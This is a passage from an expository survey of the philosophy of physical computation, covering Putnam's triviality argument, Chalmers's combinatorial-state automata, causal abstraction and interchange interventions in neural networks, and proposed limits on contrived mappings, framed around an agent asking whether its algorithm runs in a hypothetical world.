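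An agent comparing world hypotheses has less reason than Chalmers to ignore the problem, because it doesn't yet know which physical laws are true, and some of its hypotheses may allow unlimited growth. It could give these hypotheses a low prior weight, but the test would still find the agent's algorithm in places where it isn't running. Growth is also a weak safeguard over short periods, since after ten ticks the records in the two-bit example are only 1,024 times their original length.

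Sprevak argues that ordinary objects also pass the test. A rock, for example, can be treated as two adjoining halves. By Putnam's theorem, each half goes through any sequence of automaton states we choose, and we can treat conditions at the border as the input each half receives from the other. The two halves then go through the joint states (1,1), (0,1) and (1,0), with each component in its own half.

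This construction covers only the actual run. Sprevak states that extending it to other circumstances is not hard, but he doesn't show how, and Chalmers's argument about growth suggests that it is very hard. If the right half had been in a condition labelled 0, the left half would have needed to end up in a condition with a different label. The border would have to transmit every such difference, and each half would have to respond to it. Unless the rock happened to have the automaton's causal structure, it could do this only if its records grew ever longer.

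In Sprevak's own view, whether two components are independent depends partly on what they represent. This criterion might count radio frequencies as independent components but not halves of rocks. An agent could use it only if the world hypothesis by itself determined what each physical feature represents. Sprevak acknowledges that the approach brings further challenges.

### Does a CSA capture an algorithm?

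Chalmers intends CSAs to provide implementation conditions for every other kind of computation. One translates a Turing machine or a C program into a CSA, then asks whether the system implements that CSA. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, doubts that CSAs represent algorithms clearly enough for this, and objects that they can perform any computation in one step. Suppose ten components hold the binary digits of a number, and an eleventh has the rule "become 1 if the digits form a prime number, and 0 otherwise". This CSA tests any number up to 1,023 in a single step, but its rules don't specify a method for doing so. A device could satisfy them by doing trial division between steps or by looking up the answer in a table.

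An agent can avoid much of this difficulty by writing its algorithm as a CSA with small steps and simple rules, which an implementation then has to follow. But Chalmers's definition doesn't specify how small the steps should be.

Brown also objects that CSAs can "compute" functions that no computer can. The objection applies only to infinite CSAs, because each rule of a finite CSA is a finite table. If a rule can refer to infinitely many components, it can set a component to 1 exactly when the program encoded in the others eventually halts, which no algorithm can determine in general. Chalmers deals only with the finite case in his 1996 paper, and Brown complains that the restrictions needed for the infinite case remain unspecified.

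Brown also suggests that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations very similar to those CSAs were supposed to avoid. Chalmers had claimed that such CSAs escape Putnam's argument, and had used them in a second account of the person who is blind, deaf and paralysed. On that account, the person's mind depends on how neurons would respond if other neurons were in different states, so stimulation of the optic nerve need not count as input. The two-bit example supports Chalmers against clocks and dials as long as each component has its own region. Brown's suggestion becomes more plausible the more one loosens that requirement to accommodate virtual memory. Brown had already objected in *Implementation and Indeterminacy* (2004), an earlier version of his criticism, that CSAs are too loosely related to physical implementations.

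Sprevak accepts that translating a Turing machine with a finite tape into a CSA can preserve its outputs, but he denies that it must preserve the way the machine produces them. A Turing machine keeps its control states in the head and its data on the tape, and engineers usually build these from different kinds of parts. In the CSA, both are entries in one list. A Turing machine on square 1 can reach square 15,000 only by passing every square in between, whereas the rule for a CSA component can refer to any other component directly.

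One could mark some components as data and others as control, and write the rules so that distant squares never interact directly. Sprevak replies that such rules put fixed features of the machine into the same table as its program. Each new formalism would also need different repairs. In MOSAIC, a model of how the brain controls movement, outputs depend continuously on inputs and there are no synchronized steps. Miłkowski (2011) largely agrees with Chalmers's analysis of implementation, but he too thinks Chalmers pays too little attention to exactly what a system implements. These objections are strongest against using CSAs as a universal language. An agent needs an implementation condition only for the formalism in which its own algorithm is written, and if that formalism is close to a CSA, translating the algorithm into a CSA may lose little.

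A system can also implement several automata at once. Chalmers accepts this, since one computer can run two programs. He suggests that if each program were sufficient for a mind, there would be two minds, each belonging to a pair consisting of the system and a CSA. Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation leave it physically possible for one system to implement different complex automata at once, and he sees this as a challenge to the idea that running the right automaton is enough for a mind.

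In *When Physical Systems Realize Functions*, Scheutz (1999) argues that no account based on matching states to states can overcome Putnam's theorem if it keeps the standard notion of computation. He proposes replacing this approach with an account, drawn from physical theories, of when a system realizes a function. In *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?*, Scheutz (2001) proposes a definition of implementation that does not distinguish between bisimilar systems, even when their structures differ. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match the other's behaviour step by step.

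For example, one lamp has a two-position switch that flips at each press. A second lamp has a four-position wheel that advances one position at each press, and its bulb is lit in the second and fourth positions. The lamps are bisimilar, although the wheel has twice as many states as the switch. Under Chalmers's condition, the wheel implements a four-state automaton that the two-state switch can't implement. Scheutz's definition would apparently treat the lamps alike, so a system's causal structure could be more complex than the computation it implements. Scheutz thinks this doesn't harm computational theories of mind, but he is unsure what it means for functionalism.

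## Can causal models make "the same causal structure" precise?

Chalmers did not settle what makes the parts of a system independent, or which mathematical relations may connect a laptop's memory cells and pointers to the variables of the program it runs. Causality researchers have since defined when a simple model and a detailed one have the same causal structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use these definitions to build an account of implementation in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

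### Variables, mechanisms and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. This function is the variable's mechanism. The main example in Geiger and colleagues is a circuit M with four inputs, A1 to A4, each of which is 0 or 1. XNOR gives 1 if two bits are equal and 0 if they differ, and the circuit has three XNOR gates:

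B1 = A1 XNOR A2

B2 = A3 XNOR A4

C = B1 XNOR B2

C is 1 if both pairs match or if neither does. Psychologists use a task with this structure to study abstract thought in infants and animals. For example, two identical diamonds go with two identical faces, and two different shapes go with two different faces.

An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism by setting the variable to a fixed value. B1, B2 and C are all 1 when all four inputs are 0. Setting B1 to 0 then changes C to 0 but leaves B2 and the inputs unchanged. Geiger and colleagues also allow interventions that replace one function with another, such as XNOR with AND.

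A CSA becomes a causal model if we give each component a separate variable for each tick. In the two-bit example, S1 at tick 1 is the XOR of S1 and S2 at tick 0. Chalmers's strong conditionals then specify what happens at tick 1 if someone forces the variables at tick 0 to any combination of values.

### Matching interventions

Let L be a detailed model, such as a description of the voltages in a chip, and let H be a simpler one, such as a program. Run(L, i) is the list of values that the variables of L take after intervention i. An exact transformation consists of two maps. One, τ, takes settings of L's variables to settings of H's variables, and the other, ω, takes interventions on L to interventions on H. For every permitted intervention i, they must satisfy:

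τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

So we get the same result whether we intervene on L and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and apply it to H. The maps must also cover every setting of H and every permitted intervention on it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein et al., 2017) introduced the definition for probabilistic models, where both sides of the equation are probability distributions.

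How much the formula requires depends on which interventions we permit. If the only permitted intervention is to do nothing, the formula requires a match only on the actual run, so Putnam's rock satisfies it. If we may force any part of H to any value, the formula contains all of Chalmers's strong conditionals. Rubenstein and colleagues gave no criterion for choosing among a model's exact transformations. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) notes that Beckers and Halpern criticized Rubenstein and colleagues' definition.

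Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, proposed a series of alternatives. They considered the last of these, constructive abstraction, the cleanest, although they thought that weaker relations would suit some applications better. In a constructive abstraction, each variable X of H has its own group of variables in L, written Π_X. The groups do not overlap, and some variables of L may belong to no group. A map π_X turns the values in the group into a value of X. Forcing the group to values s must then have the same effect, after translation, as forcing X to π_X(s):

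τ(Run(L, Π_X ← s)) = Run(H, X ← π_X(s))

The equation must also hold when someone forces several groups at once, or none. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes this as the strongest notion of abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's paper. This notion closely resembles Chalmers's condition for CSAs, but it requires separate groups of variables where he required separate regions of space.

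### A small network that implements the circuit

Geiger and colleagues show that M is a constructive abstraction of a neural network N with thirteen variables. N has four inputs, X1 to X4, two hidden layers of four units each, and an output Y. The function ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0. If P1 to P4 are the units of the first hidden layer and Q1 to Q4 those of the second, the mechanisms are:

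P1 = ReLU(X1 − X2), P2 = ReLU(X2 − X1)

P3 = ReLU(X3 − X4), P4 = ReLU(X4 − X3)

Q1 = ReLU(P1 + P2 − P3 − P4), Q2 = ReLU(P3 + P4 − P1 − P2)

Q3 = ReLU(P1 + P2), Q4 = ReLU(P3 + P4)

Y = ReLU(Q1 + Q2 − 0.99 Q3 − 0.99 Q4)

P1 and P2 are both 0 when X1 equals X2, and otherwise one of them is positive. B1 therefore corresponds to the group {P1, P2} and is 1 when P1 and P2 are equal. B2 corresponds to {P3, P4} in the same way. C corresponds to Y and is 1 when Y is 0. Nothing in M corresponds to the second hidden layer.

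| Inputs | P1 to P4 | Q1 to Q4 | Y | B1, B2, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

We can test an intervention by running N on the inputs 1, 0, 0, 0 while giving P1 and P2 the values they would have had on 0, 0, 0, 0. Y drops from 0.01 to 0, so C changes from 0 to 1. Forcing B1 to 1 in the circuit has the same effect. Setting a variable to the value it would have had on another input is called an interchange intervention.

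The match fails for values that N never reaches on its own. Suppose someone forces P1 and P2 to 3 while X3 equals X4. Since P1 and P2 are equal, B1 should be 1, and so should C. But Y is now 6 − 5.94 = 0.06, so C is 0. The definition allows π_X to be undefined for some values, so the mapping can leave such cases out.

### Changing the variables

Trained networks are rarely as tidy as N, because they spread each piece of information over many units. In earlier work, Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the matching task and could not find groups of units that corresponded to B1 and B2. They found the circuit after rotating the space of a layer's activations, which replaces each unit's activation with a weighted sum of all the activations in the layer.

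Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore allow a translation, an invertible redescription of a system's variables, before grouping the variables. They say L implements H, relative to a permitted class of translations, if H is a constructive abstraction of some translation of L in that class. Because L is a causal model, someone has to choose a causal model of a brain or a rock before asking what it implements. A world hypothesis might supply one, with a variable for each physical quantity at each moment and the law of change as the mechanism.

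Translations can handle the cases that were a problem for Chalmers's requirement of separate regions. For radio waves that share a space, a Fourier transform turns a signal's strength at successive moments into the strength of each frequency, which can then be a separate variable. This transform is linear, meaning each new variable is a weighted sum of the old ones. For virtual memory, a translation could swap the contents of the cell the pointer refers to with those of a fixed cell. The swap is easy to undo, but it isn't linear, because the pointer's value determines which cells are involved.

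A rewired circuit, M*, shows how far translation can go. It has the same inputs and gives the same answers as M, but it computes the answer in one step and then copies it:

D1 = A1 XNOR A2

D2 = (A1 XNOR A2) XNOR (A3 XNOR A4)

C = D2

Nothing in M* depends on D1, so changing D1 leaves C the same, whereas changing B1 in M always changes C. M is therefore not a constructive abstraction of M* when the inputs and output correspond to themselves. But suppose we rename D1 as B1 and replace D2 with a new variable, B2 = D1 XNOR D2. This variable has the same value as B2 in the original circuit for every input, and we can recover D2 as D1 XNOR B2. The translated model is exactly M, so M* implements M if we permit this translation.

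A simple intervention on M can correspond to a complicated one on M*. To force B1 to 1, we must set D1 to 1 in M* and replace D2's mechanism with A3 XNOR A4. To force B1 to 0, we must set D1 to 0 and replace D2's mechanism with A3 XOR A4. If all the inputs are 0, the second operation makes D1, D2 and C 0. In the translated variables, B1 is 0, B2 is 1 and C is 0, as they would be in M. Geiger and colleagues accept that people may feel strongly that M* does not run M, even though someone who can rewire M* in these ways can produce every effect that M predicts.

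### When every translation is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we permit every invertible translation of a network's layers, a neural network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
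3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in a suitable order, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

The theorem covers interventions that set variables to values they would have had on other inputs, or after other interventions of the same kind.

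The proof works roughly like this for the circuit M. Suppose a network solves the matching task and has a hidden layer of three units. We can number the sixteen possible inputs from 0 to 15 by reading each input's four bits as a binary number.

1. By the second assumption, each input produces its own state in the hidden layer. Translate each of these sixteen states into three new variables, all equal to the input's number. The input 1, 0, 0, 0 is number 8, so its state becomes (8, 8, 8).
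2. Let the first variable stand for B1, with the label 1 if the first two bits of the number are equal. Let the second stand for B2, with the label 1 if the last two bits are equal. The third is a spare that records the actual input.
3. Suppose the network is running on input 0, and an intervention gives B1 the value it would have had on input 8. The new variables are now (8, 0, 0). No input produces this combination by itself, so the translation can match it with any unused state of the hidden layer. B1 is 0 and B2 is 1, so M would output 0. Choose an unused state from which the network outputs 0.
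4. Do the same for every other combination. There are 16³ = 4,096 in total, and 4,080 of them never arise without an intervention. Activations are real numbers, so there are always enough unused states that lead to the right output.

The network may never compare the two members of a pair. Whoever constructs the translation makes the comparisons, works out what M would output, and picks a hidden state that produces it.

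### What the experiments found

The theorem shows that a translation exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained translations and tested them on new interventions. Their measure, interchange-intervention accuracy, is the proportion of interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's output under the corresponding intervention. They compared linear translations with non-linear ones built from reversible neural networks.

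The first task was the one M solves, except that each item was a list of four numbers. A small trained network got it right more than 99% of the time. Sutter and colleagues tested one algorithm that works out whether each pair matches, as M does, and another that has a separate variable only for the first pair. Under linear translations, accuracy for both algorithms fell substantially in the third layer. Under non-linear translations, it was close to perfect in every layer, and for the algorithm that checks both pairs it exceeded 80% even in an untrained network with random weights.

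For a third algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer directly, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of translation. This is probably because the non-linear translations were too small to represent the complicated function that the proof requires. Accuracy on the training examples never exceeded 55% when there were 1,280,000 of them, but exceeded 99% when there were only 1,000. No two of 1,280,000 random inputs produced the same hidden state, so the network did not seem to have lost the information.

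In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained two networks to use different formulas that always give the same answer. The first used "(p and q) or (q and r)" and the second used "q and (p or r)", where p, q and r each state that a certain pair matches. In the first network's second layer, linear translations gave near-perfect accuracy for the correct formula and about 75% for the other. For the second network, accuracy for the wrong formula was about 65%. With non-linear translations, the difference almost disappeared in both networks. Because each network's algorithm was known in advance, this is strong evidence that an unrestricted test can't identify which algorithm a system uses.

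Sutter and colleagues also studied Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second person named and then outputs the other name. Only the two largest models learned the task, but non-linear translations reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. These models violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not cover them.

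The result for untrained models depended on using the same names in the training and test sentences. When the names differed, non-linear translations failed on an untrained model with 410 million parameters but still worked perfectly on the trained one. Linear translations also did reasonably well on the trained model. So the translations that succeeded on untrained models had probably memorized particular names.

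### Comparison with Putnam's result

Sutter and colleagues' theorem resembles Putnam's claim about systems with the right inputs and outputs, but it doesn't need the input memory and dial that Chalmers had to add. Each layer already serves as an input memory, because different inputs always leave it in different states.

The theorem also applies to algorithms with several variables. Chalmers had ruled out trivial implementations of these by requiring each variable to occupy a separate region, but an unrestricted translation can turn arbitrary features of a whole layer into separate variables. Chalmers's 2012 requirement that internal states be causally connected to outputs would not help either, because intervening on a network's translated variables does change its output.

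Chalmers's argument about growth still partly holds. In the example with sixteen inputs, each new variable must have sixteen possible values, which takes 4 bits. If the next layer also contained two variables of the algorithm, the proof would need each of them to distinguish all 4,096 combinations, which takes 12 bits, and one layer later each would need 36. The proof can ignore this growth because it treats activations as real numbers with unlimited digits. An ordinary computer stores each activation in a fixed number of bits, so the construction would soon run out of them. But the algorithms in the experiments had only one or two internal variables, too few for this to matter. The limit on precision also does not protect an agent whose world hypothesis contains continuous fields with exact values.

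### Does an implementation have to explain anything?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but are still inclined to count every translation. They think that a causal account of a system should show how to control it and what would happen if things were different, and that even a contrived translation does this. Such a translation also lets someone change one variable of the algorithm without disturbing the others. They point out that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding some translations. This is true of the copying algorithm, but the translations for the other algorithms could be learned.

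According to Geiger and colleagues, a contrived translation lacks explanatory value. A good explanation helps predict what a system will do with new inputs, after more training, or on a task that nobody has fully specified. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike in the relevant way, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she uses the algorithm M, she should be able to compare shapes with arrows too, because she only has to treat the arrows as A3 and A4. A translation built to fit her responses to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which linear translations helped predict how models would perform on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

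This reply suits a scientist better than it suits an agent that wants to know whether its algorithm runs in a hypothetical world. The agent needs a yes-or-no answer, and under the permissive definition the answer is yes for any network that meets the five assumptions. The agent could still read off its percepts, because the theorem keeps the inputs and outputs fixed, but it could not distinguish its own algorithm from any other that gives the same responses.

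Geiger and colleagues hold that good explanations suit the goals, interests and background knowledge of the people who use them. If the agent instead required a good explanation, its answer would depend partly on those people, but it should depend only on the world and the algorithm. The agent also has less use for such explanations, because a world hypothesis is a complete description. In principle, the agent can use it to calculate how a system would respond to any new input without first identifying the system's algorithm.

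The agent could try to test objectively whether a translation generalizes by constructing it from some inputs and checking it on others. The experiment with unfamiliar names suggests that this would exclude some untrained networks. But the translation in the proof already covers every possible input, so none remain to check it on. The agent would need a rule for constructing translations from a sample, or a limit on how complex they may be. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a translation's complexity against its accuracy.

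Imperfect hardware creates a further problem for yes-or-no answers. If a network agrees with M except on one pair of inputs, then strictly speaking it implements a variant of M that contains the error. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, allow an abstraction to be wrong by some amount α, which depends on how the distance between outcomes is measured. Under certain conditions, they can find a detailed model close to the original that the simpler model abstracts exactly. A laptop with rare memory faults could then count as close to a faultless one, but the agent would have to decide how to measure the distance and how large α may be.

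The agent could also permit only linear translations. This would give a definite answer and would have identified the right formula in the networks with known algorithms. But it would exclude the pointer-dependent swap for virtual memory, and it would miss the non-linear form in which some small trained recurrent networks store sequences. Whether a translation is linear also depends on how we describe the system. The translation from M* to M isn't linear in ordinary arithmetic, but it is linear apart from a constant in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0 and D1 XNOR D2 is D1 + D2 + 1.

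## What could rule out contrived mappings?

A system passes each of the tests so far if at least one suitable mapping exists, however strange that mapping is. Engineers rarely notice this freedom in choosing a mapping, because a computer's designer decides which voltage means 1. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, study systems for which nobody has made that decision, such as brains, insect colonies and turbulent flows. An agent that examines a world hypothesis is not given a mapping either, even if that world contains an ordinary laptop.

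### Free choice of decoder

Wolpert and Korbel describe a physical system by a set of states X and a rule f, where f(t, t′, x) is the state the system reaches at time t′ if it is in x at time t. A computational machine has its own set of states Y and its own rule g. An encoding φ assigns to each machine state y a set of physical states φ(y), and these sets do not overlap. The system emulates the machine if, for every y and every pair of times,

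f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y))

Every physical state in the set for y must therefore evolve into the set for y's successor. Inverting φ gives the decoding map. Wolpert and Korbel mainly ask which machines a given system emulates.

If each jump counts as one step, a clock hand that jumps through twelve positions can emulate machines that cycle through 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 states, and no others. It can't emulate a cycle of five, because any position assigned to the cycle's first state would have to lead, after five jumps, to another position assigned to that state. Counting in fives around the clock reaches all twelve positions, so all of them would be assigned to the first state and none would be left for the other four.

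A universal Turing machine takes a program p and an input x, and gives the output p would give on x. Wolpert and Korbel prove that if a physical system can act as a universal machine, some decoding makes it compute what any chosen program p′ computes. The decoding in their proof uses only the starting states that encode p′ together with some input, and maps each of those states to that input. Rule 110, a one-dimensional cellular automaton, is universal when it has infinitely many cells, so it runs any program under a suitable decoding.

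This result is less alarming for an agent than it sounds, because the proof shows only that a Rule 110 world could run the agent. A world hypothesis includes an initial state, so the agent can check whether that state encodes its program. The proof also compares only inputs and outputs. Wolpert and Korbel state that "with some more work" it extends to step-by-step emulation, but they don't give the argument. A universal machine usually needs many steps to imitate one step of another machine, whereas their definition uses the same time steps for both.

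They add that many non-universal systems also fit infinitely many machines under different decodings. An agent free to choose any decoder will therefore often get a long list of machines and no reason to prefer one.

### Physically similar states

One proposed limit allows a mapping to group physical states only if they naturally belong together. *Computation in Context* (Curtis-Trudel, 2024) credits Peter Godfrey-Smith with an appeal to naturalness. In a modern digital circuit, voltages near 0 count as low, and voltages near 2 or 3 volts count as high. Putnam's state a combines the conditions of a rock during four unrelated minutes, so a rule that requires grouped states to be similar excludes it.

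But dissimilar physical states can also count as the same computational state in an ordinary computer. The same value of a variable may be stored as a charge in a memory chip or a magnetized patch on a disk, or sent as a pulse in a cable. These have little in common except what the computer does with them. A rule strict enough to exclude Putnam's state might exclude the laptop too, and Chalmers saw no objective place to draw the line. The agent would also need a measure of similarity that works in worlds with physics unlike ours.

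Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, replaces similarity with separation. Let F be one step of the physical system, G one step of the abstract machine, and Π the map from physical to abstract states. The condition is

Π(F(x)) = G(Π(x))

for every physical state x in the relevant range. In addition, physical states with different labels must lie more than 2ε apart, where ε is the uncertainty in the physical state, and each transition must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ despite noise.

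This condition excludes mappings whose labels change when a few molecules move. It doesn't exclude Chalmers's clock and dial, because the positions of a good clock are far apart and states with the same label don't have to form a single region. Clock positions 1, 3 and 5 can still share the label A. Requiring each label to cover a single region would exclude this mapping, but it would probably also exclude the laptop's scattered memory.

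### Short mappings

Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, prefers mappings with lower Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes the mapping. Each mapping consists of two functions. One takes physical states to machine states, and the other takes the machine's inputs to interventions on the physical system. To qualify for comparison, a mapping must turn counterfactuals about the machine into true counterfactuals about the system.

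Length alone doesn't exclude every contrived mapping. A clock implements an automaton without inputs under the mapping "read the clock, run the automaton for that many steps, and report its state". A program for this mapping is barely longer than a program for the automaton, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Millhouse's criterion, explained in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018), also takes the machine's own complexity into account. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent's algorithm takes 10,000 bits to describe. A contrived mapping that reruns the algorithm takes 10,100 bits, about as many as the algorithm itself. A mapping for a laptop takes 600 bits, about 6% as many, to specify which voltages count as 1 and where the variables are. Comparing the lengths of the mapping and the algorithm is much less useful for a small machine such as the even-odd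 automaton, because even an uncontrived mapping for the desk lamp may be longer than the automaton's description.

The lengths also depend on the programming language. Changing the language alters them by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But this constant may be larger than the difference in length between two rival mappings. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the contrived mapping.

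A simplicity ranking gives a yes-or-no answer only if someone sets a threshold. Millhouse treats implementation as a matter of degree and considers thresholds without endorsing one. An agent could accept degrees, but it would need to decide what to expect in a world that runs its algorithm only slightly. If it gave less weight to worlds that need longer mappings, it would again have to choose how heavily to penalize length.

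David Joslin raised a different objection, that features such as virtual memory make the correct mappings for real computers complicated. *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* replies that Joslin overstates how complicated they are. "Follow the pointer and read that cell" is a short instruction, even though a list of every cell the pointer might reach is long. Joslin also imagined a harmless computer virus that works on the digits of π for a few steps, then moves to another computer with its results. Millhouse thinks the computation at each stop would meet his criterion, but he knows of no work on what makes these stages a single computation over time.

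### Limits on the decoder's work

Kolmogorov complexity does not measure how much computation a mapping does, so one could limit that computation directly. Wolpert and Korbel note that people often tacitly assume the encoder and decoder do no significant computation. In the extreme case, the encoder puts the final answer into the starting state, and the physical system only has to keep it there. They suggest requiring both maps to run in polynomial time, so that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

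Suppose someone claims that a waterfall plays perfect chess on boards of any size. Perfect play on an n-by-n board provably takes exponential time in the worst case. If the encoder and decoder run in polynomial time, they can't compute perfect play on their own, so the waterfall would have to do some of the computation. The claim fails because the waterfall almost certainly doesn't.

The limit excludes much less when the algorithm is fast. The machine that always outputs 0 but records its inputs counted as a prime-tester because the mapping did the divisions. Each blank in the record adds one division, so the decoder runs in time polynomial in the record's length. The same method works for any algorithm whose individual steps are fast, because the decoder can replay the algorithm from the record.

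Complexity theorists face a similar difficulty when they compare problems that are all solvable in polynomial time. They often limit the translation between problems to memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. A decoder with so little memory probably couldn't replay a complicated algorithm, but nobody has proved this. It could still replay trial division, which requires little more than a counter.

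Another test is whether the physical system lets someone with the encoder and decoder get the answer faster than they could without it. A waterfall plausibly wouldn't help with ordinary chess, but this too is unproved. The test also excludes slow computers, such as an abacus, which still adds even when its user could have done the sum faster without it.

Wolpert and Korbel point out that a polynomial limit on the maps may be too strict when the computation itself takes longer than polynomial time. They suggest letting the maps be as powerful as the computation, but then a map may be able to do the whole computation. A polynomial limit also concerns how the work grows with problem size. For one agent with a fixed maximum input length, a finite lookup table is enough, so the limit would need to be a number of steps on a specified machine.

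### States that carry no extra information

Anderson and Piccinini's robust mapping account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, has three conditions:

1. For every value of every variable in the computation, some part of the system has physical states that map to it.
2. Physical transitions map to the corresponding computational transitions.
3. Each physical state reveals exactly as much about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps to.

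Suppose we label the successive temperatures of a rock in the morning sun 0, 1, 0, 1. The third condition excludes the rock because we can tell the first 0 from the second by the temperature but not by the label. For the same reason, it excludes clocks and memories that record every input.

The third condition may exclude too much. In the earlier example of the lamp with the four-position wheel, the bulb is lit in positions two and four. If the wheel started in position one, we can infer from position four that the bulb must have been lit before, but we can't infer this from the label "lit". The lamp therefore seems to violate the condition, although it works well as a switch.

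A laptop has the same difficulty if we consider its exact microscopic state. Heat, wear and stored timestamps carry traces of earlier steps, so two physical states with the same label may contain different amounts of information about the past. The laptop can satisfy the condition only if we restrict the condition to certain physical variables, such as the voltages that matter to the circuit, and the agent would then have to choose those variables.

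### Meaning, function and use

On semantic accounts, only states that represent something count as computational. Curtis-Trudel lists Shagrir and Michael Rescorla among those who propose limits based on representation. These limits exclude a rock if its temperature represents nothing of the relevant kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that computability theory doesn't seem to presuppose representation. It is also hard to specify which uses of representations count as computation, since painting a picture uses them too.

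A semantic limit on mappings would also require an agent to assume much of the link between physics and percepts that its search was meant to find. In Frances Egan's version of the semantic account, computational states represent only mathematical objects, so physically identical systems always have the same contents. But those contents come from a computational theory of the system, which the agent is still looking for.

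Piccinini's mechanistic account instead defines a computer as a system of organized parts whose function is to process certain states according to rules, whatever the states are made of. This excludes rocks and hurricanes, which have no such function. The account also explains errors. If a laptop that should compute f gives the wrong output, a causal account implies that it computed something else, whereas the mechanistic account implies that it failed to compute f. An agent could therefore recognize its algorithm on a machine with an occasional fault.

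The difficulty is explaining what gives a part its function. If function depends on a history of design or natural selection, a perfect copy of the agent's computer that formed by chance would not run any algorithm. *Should Physical Computation be Understood Mechanistically* objects that the notion of mechanism is not fundamental or general enough to explain what makes something a physical computer.

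Horsman, Stepney and colleagues propose in *When does a physical system compute?* (2013) that a system computes when someone or something uses it to model an abstract process by encoding inputs and decoding results. On this definition, a world without any such user would contain no computation. Dehghani adds that the framework deliberately leaves the choice of representation unrestricted, which makes it vulnerable to Putnam's objection.

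Curtis-Trudel thinks a universal limit is unnecessary. A pile of playing cards is one pack or fifty-two cards, depending on what we count, but this doesn't make counting trivial. Similarly, a circuit might output 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. It computes AND if 5 volts means 1, and OR if 5 volts means 0. Once an engineer has fixed a labelling for good practical reasons, whether the circuit computes AND is an empirical question. This reply explains how engineers avoid triviality, but it doesn't help an agent for which the right labelling is itself in question.

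### The system's own organization

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) try to remove the observer altogether. They propose two necessary conditions for a computational property on which consciousness could depend. Renaming the system's variables must not change the property. The property must also rest on several variables that constrain one another, and interventions must reveal this organization. A bimetallic strip that bends as it warms fails the second condition because, in their simplified description, it has only one variable. A lookup table fails because it only lists results.

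Ma and Kanai accept that someone must choose the system's boundary, its variables and the permitted interventions. They argue that these choices are not arbitrary, because a poor choice leads us to predict effects that interventions fail to produce, whereas a label such as "1" can't be wrong in this way. This is a good argument against choices that lead to false predictions. But contrived mappings can lead to true predictions, as Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows for a wide class of interventions on neural networks.

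After these choices, Ma and Kanai want the system's own dynamics to determine how finely we describe it. One of the measures they mention, effective information, estimates how much we learn about a system's next state from knowing its current state, when we set the current state at random with every state equally likely. Suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it moves at random to one of those three, and from the fourth it stays where it is. The effective information is about 0.81 bits. If we merge the first three states, the system has two states that each lead only to themselves, and the effective information rises to 1 bit, so by this measure, we would choose the coarser description.

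But the world an agent is considering may have deterministic and reversible microscopic laws. If that world has N possible states, its finest description has log₂ N bits of effective information, and every coarser description has less. The measure would therefore always select the finest description, in which the agent's algorithm is unlikely to appear. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that different measures can select different levels in the same system, and they do not choose among the measures.

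Dehghani's closure condition is also meant to depend on the system itself. Suppose a system can undergo several physical operations, and F_o is the effect of operation o. In an autonomous computer, an internal readout state y selects the next operation through a physical rule C:

x_{n+1} = F_{C(y_n)}(x_n)

Dehghani applies this to a droplet bouncing on a vibrating bath. Each bounce creates waves that last for a while, and their slope steers the droplet, so they serve as a memory of its path. In an experiment by Perrard, Fort and Couder, shifting the bounce by half a cycle made the droplet retrace its path and erase the waves as it went. Dehghani doesn't count this as an autonomous computer, because the experimenters chose when to make the shift. A detector in the bath that triggered the shift would satisfy the closure condition.

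Whether the system satisfies closure depends on where we draw its boundary. The droplet and the experimenters together do select their own operations, and a complete world hypothesis includes the experimenters. Closure also excludes little by itself. Dehghani notes that a controller that simply alternates between two operations satisfies it.

### Searching for a mapping

Even an agent with a satisfactory limit would have to find the permitted mappings. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so no program can always find the length of the shortest mapping. An agent can run more and more candidate programs and may eventually find a short mapping that works, but it can't in general establish that no shorter one exists, because some shorter programs may run forever.

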